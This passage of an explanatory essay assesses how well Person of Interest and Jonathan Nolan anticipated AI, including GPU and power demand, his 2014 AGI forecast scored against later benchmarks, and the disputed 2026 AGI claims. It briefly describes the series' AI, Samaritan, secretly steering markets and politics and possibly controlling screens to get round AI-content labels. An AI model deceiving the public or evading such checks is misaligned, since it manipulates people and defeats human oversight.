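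The second example is a gunfight over video-game consoles, which the Machine's allies want for their graphics chips. These chips, called GPUs, draw game images by doing many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network requires the same kind of arithmetic, so AI companies now buy GPUs in enormous numbers and have often struggled to get enough. The writers were right that hardware would become precious, but Semafor may be reading the later shortage into the scene. The consoles are PlayStation 3s, and the US Air Force had built its supercomputer out of them mainly for their unusual central processor rather than their graphics chips.

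In Semafor's third example, Samaritan needs energy and organises a large theft of generators. This is probably the series' best specific prediction, because companies building AI data centres now have trouble getting enough electricity. It was already public knowledge that computing used a lot of power. In September 2011, Google disclosed that it was using about 260 megawatts around the clock, roughly a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The writers correctly assumed that a much more powerful AI would make this a serious problem.

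Nolan made much the same point to Semafor, and his account is more accurate than most of the articles about him. He said he wouldn't credit the writers with any gift for prophecy, since "the pieces of it were right there if you cared to look at them".

In November 2026, Yu (2026) judged such claims more strictly in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, ranking stories by fifteen criteria worth up to five points each. The criteria covered how people built AI, what it can do and how they use it. First place went to Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about two people who spend years teaching digital creatures that a company sells as companions. When the company collapses, the pair have to find money to keep the creatures running.

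By Yu's criteria, *Person of Interest* would do well on human feedback and repeated attempts, because Finch discards 42 versions of the Machine and teaches the next one. It would also do well on AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software and services, because the Machine founds companies, hires typists and buys payphones. Chatbots could do nothing like that when ChatGPT appeared, but developers have since built many agents.

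The Machine's near infallibility would count against the series. Real AI is uneven, and can solve a very hard problem and then fail at something a child can do. Yu praised Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) for showing this unevenness, since its computer can handle the engineering of a lunar colony but can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny.

The biggest difference between *Person of Interest* and reality is that hardly anyone in the series knows AI exists, whereas real companies advertise their AI and let almost anybody use it. The writers imagined what AI would do to people who were unaware of it, but not everyday uses such as students asking it to write their essays.

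They also wrote little about AI that does scientific research, including research on AI. A LessWrong reader had complained about this gap in 2014. Even Yu's five highest-ranked works all scored zero for research discovery. Yu also found no story from before 2017 that clearly described the transformer, the design that today's language models use to work out how the words in a text relate to one another.

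### What Nolan says now

On January 23, 2024, the astrophysicist Janna Levin interviewed Nolan at the Sundance Film Festival. Ornelas reported in *Science vs. Fiction* that Nolan found the new technology "equal parts horrifying and exciting". He wanted protection from it but was also eager to see what it could do. He said that much human work consists of digesting information, and that if companies used AI to replace whole categories of workers, those people would lose their incomes.

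Nolan was most worried about deception. He expected AI's manipulation of social media and public opinion to be "a disaster". He said he was afraid of humans "misusing or being misled by these technologies", not of Evan Rachel Wood as a robot.

The audience at Sundance had good reason to care about jobs, because Hollywood's writers had been on strike for five months until the previous September, partly over studios' use of AI. In 2025, when Semafor asked whether he used AI to write screenplays or give notes on them, Nolan replied, "Oh God, no," and called that "crossing the Rubicon". He brought up the strike and the idea that art requires human intention.

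In the same interview he spoke far more dramatically about AI in general. He said it had long felt like "the story of our time", because people were living just before "the emergence of another sentient species on our planet", and this was "happening right now". Sentience means the ability to feel, so this is a much bolder claim than saying a machine is intelligent, and Nolan didn't explain what had persuaded him.

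Nolan was less sure in Drummond's interview, which WIRED published on February 3, 2026. Nine months earlier he had talked about a new species, but now he was torn between two views of language models. He wanted AI-generated video to have a visible label. He called himself a techno-optimist but distrusted what he described as a "frothy" moment.

Nolan seems to have used "techno-optimist" to mean only that he expects technology to do more good than harm. The word can also suggest the views of the investor Marc Andreessen, who had used it in a 2023 manifesto against slowing technology down. Nolan is unlikely to share those views, because he complained in 2018 that no government agency was responsible for regulating AI.

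"Frothy" usually describes a market in which excitement has driven prices above what companies are worth. Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that later changes the world, as they did on railways and the early internet, so Nolan can distrust the excitement and believe in AI without contradicting himself.

### How his views changed

Nolan's optimism dates from at least 2014, when he was looking forward to AGI. His worry about manipulation also goes back years, at least to his 2016 remarks about Facebook.

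But the manipulator in his 2015 game of "What if it already happened?" was an AI with its own plan, secretly steering markets and politics, while at Sundance he was talking about people who use AI to deceive others. Both might produce the same false video, but they call for different precautions. A compulsory label could help viewers recognise fakes made with ordinary commercial software, though a determined liar would look for software that doesn't add one. A label would not stop an AI like Samaritan, which could control the screens that display it.

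Nolan also began to give more attention to the risk to jobs. In 2014 he had talked mostly about the race to build AGI, but by 2024 he was thinking about the workers AGI would replace. His own profession had just gone on strike over the issue.

Nolan also seems to have lost some of his confidence. In 2014 he trusted friends in Silicon Valley enough to publicly predict when AGI would arrive. By 2026 he was warning about the same industry's excitement, even though its products had become much better.

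These changes are easy to overstate. Plageman gave the strongest warnings about existential risk in 2014, and he was not in the later interviews. Nolan was also promoting a story about a war between AIs in 2014, while by 2026 he was promoting *Fallout*, in which people destroy the world with nuclear weapons. His remark about a new sentient species shows that he was still thinking about what AI might become. He talked more about human misuse because there was much more of it by then.

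### Was AGI ten years away?

Nolan's ten-year forecast and the five-to-ten-year range he gave io9 both ran out in 2024. By then, chatbots could hold a conversation on almost any subject, write essays and short programs, and answer many exam questions better than most people. They were much worse at long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures this by how long a task takes a skilled person. A system has a "horizon" of one hour if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that no system had reached eight hours, and that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year. At that rate it had more than tripled since the end of 2024, when Nolan's deadline passed, so it must have been under two and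 a half hours then. METR's tasks are mostly about software, one of the areas where AI does best. Failing half the time on two-hour tasks would be unacceptable in most jobs.

The companies' leaders didn't think they had built AGI either. In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within the next five years. These leaders had strong commercial reasons to announce AGI early, so it counts heavily against Nolan that they still put it in the future. A month later, Semafor wrote that his forecast "now seems about right", although the ten years were already over.

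The question became much harder in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both had a financial interest in the answer, since OpenAI sells the model and NVIDIA sells the chips it needs.

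AGI Society compared the model against tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments without written instructions and work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which made it look well short of human ability, but 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "proto-AGI". He saw major advances in computer use, rapid learning and reasoning over long periods, but no proof yet that it could invent in an open-ended way, match human intelligence across the whole range of real life, or outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The objection about invention soon looked weaker, as by November Yu was treating it as an ordinary fact that AI agents could discover new results in mathematics.

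In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Australian specialists disputed Brockman's claim. The disagreement was partly about what "AGI" means. Musser wrote in Scientific American's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term had once been confined to technical papers and that its meaning had shifted.

Two of the people Nolan credited with advising him are still working towards more capable systems. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That would be 2028 or 2029, close to the date Ray Kurzweil gave long before Nolan's forecast. Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, said the same week that the company's AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing difficult cases.

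AI had also begun to speed up its own development. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was quite uncertain, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed.

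Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. They were watching for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which they defined roughly as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human ones working without AI. All of them now expected this in 2027, probably only months away, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

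A superhuman AI researcher is a higher standard than Nolan's in one respect, because most people couldn't do that job either. AI could be as intelligent as an ordinary person long before it could replace the best researchers in the world. The verdict on Nolan therefore depends on which standard he has to meet:

| Standard | Met by the end of 2024? | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| "Some roughly human-like form of intelligence", as Nolan told io9 | Arguably | Yes |
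| About as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks | Few people thought so | Disputed |
| Able to do most human professions as well as a typical human, as Müller and Bostrom put it | No | No |
| Preferable to the world's best human AI researchers, as Lifland and colleagues put it | No | No, but they expect it in 2027 |

The first standard is so vague that it is hard to fail. A chatbot that talks fluently about anything is "roughly human-like" in an obvious sense, and ChatGPT was released well within the range Nolan gave. But in the BuzzFeed interview he meant a machine about as intelligent as a human, which is the second standard, and AI hadn't met it by 2024. The third includes the work of nurses, cooks and plumbers, which needs a body as well as a mind, so AI could meet the second standard years before the third.

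Nolan's forecast was wrong by the definition he gave BuzzFeed. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If "pretty confident" meant 80%, Nolan scored 0.64, worse than the 0.25 he would have got with a 50% forecast. The typical highly cited researcher in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance by 2024 and scored 0.01.

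Nolan does much better when judged by how close he came to the right year. The survey's respondents as a group put the 50% mark at 2040, so he will have been closer than they were if AGI arrives before 2032, the midpoint between that year and his own date. If Hassabis is right, Nolan was four or five years too early and the respondents' middle estimate was more than a decade too late.

This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who were answering a question about professions. They also never said that AGI would arrive in 2040. Their answers imply roughly a one in four chance of AGI by 2028 or 2029, so its arrival then would hardly refute them. Still, most of them thought AGI was probably decades away, and Nolan was right that it was close enough for people to worry about immediately.

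His claims about who would build it have also held up well. Private companies, including Google, are leading the race, as he predicted. He was less perceptive about Facebook, since two of the companies whose leaders made the best-known predictions in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't exist in 2014.

Nolan thought AGI might arrive without anyone knowing, and he was mostly wrong about the secrecy. Companies do keep unfinished models to themselves, but OpenAI publicly presented Astra as the possible beginning of AGI. Brockman said people might recognise the moment only in hindsight. If Brockman is right, Nolan was correct that AGI could arrive without general agreement that it had, but the cause was the lack of a clear definition rather than secrecy.
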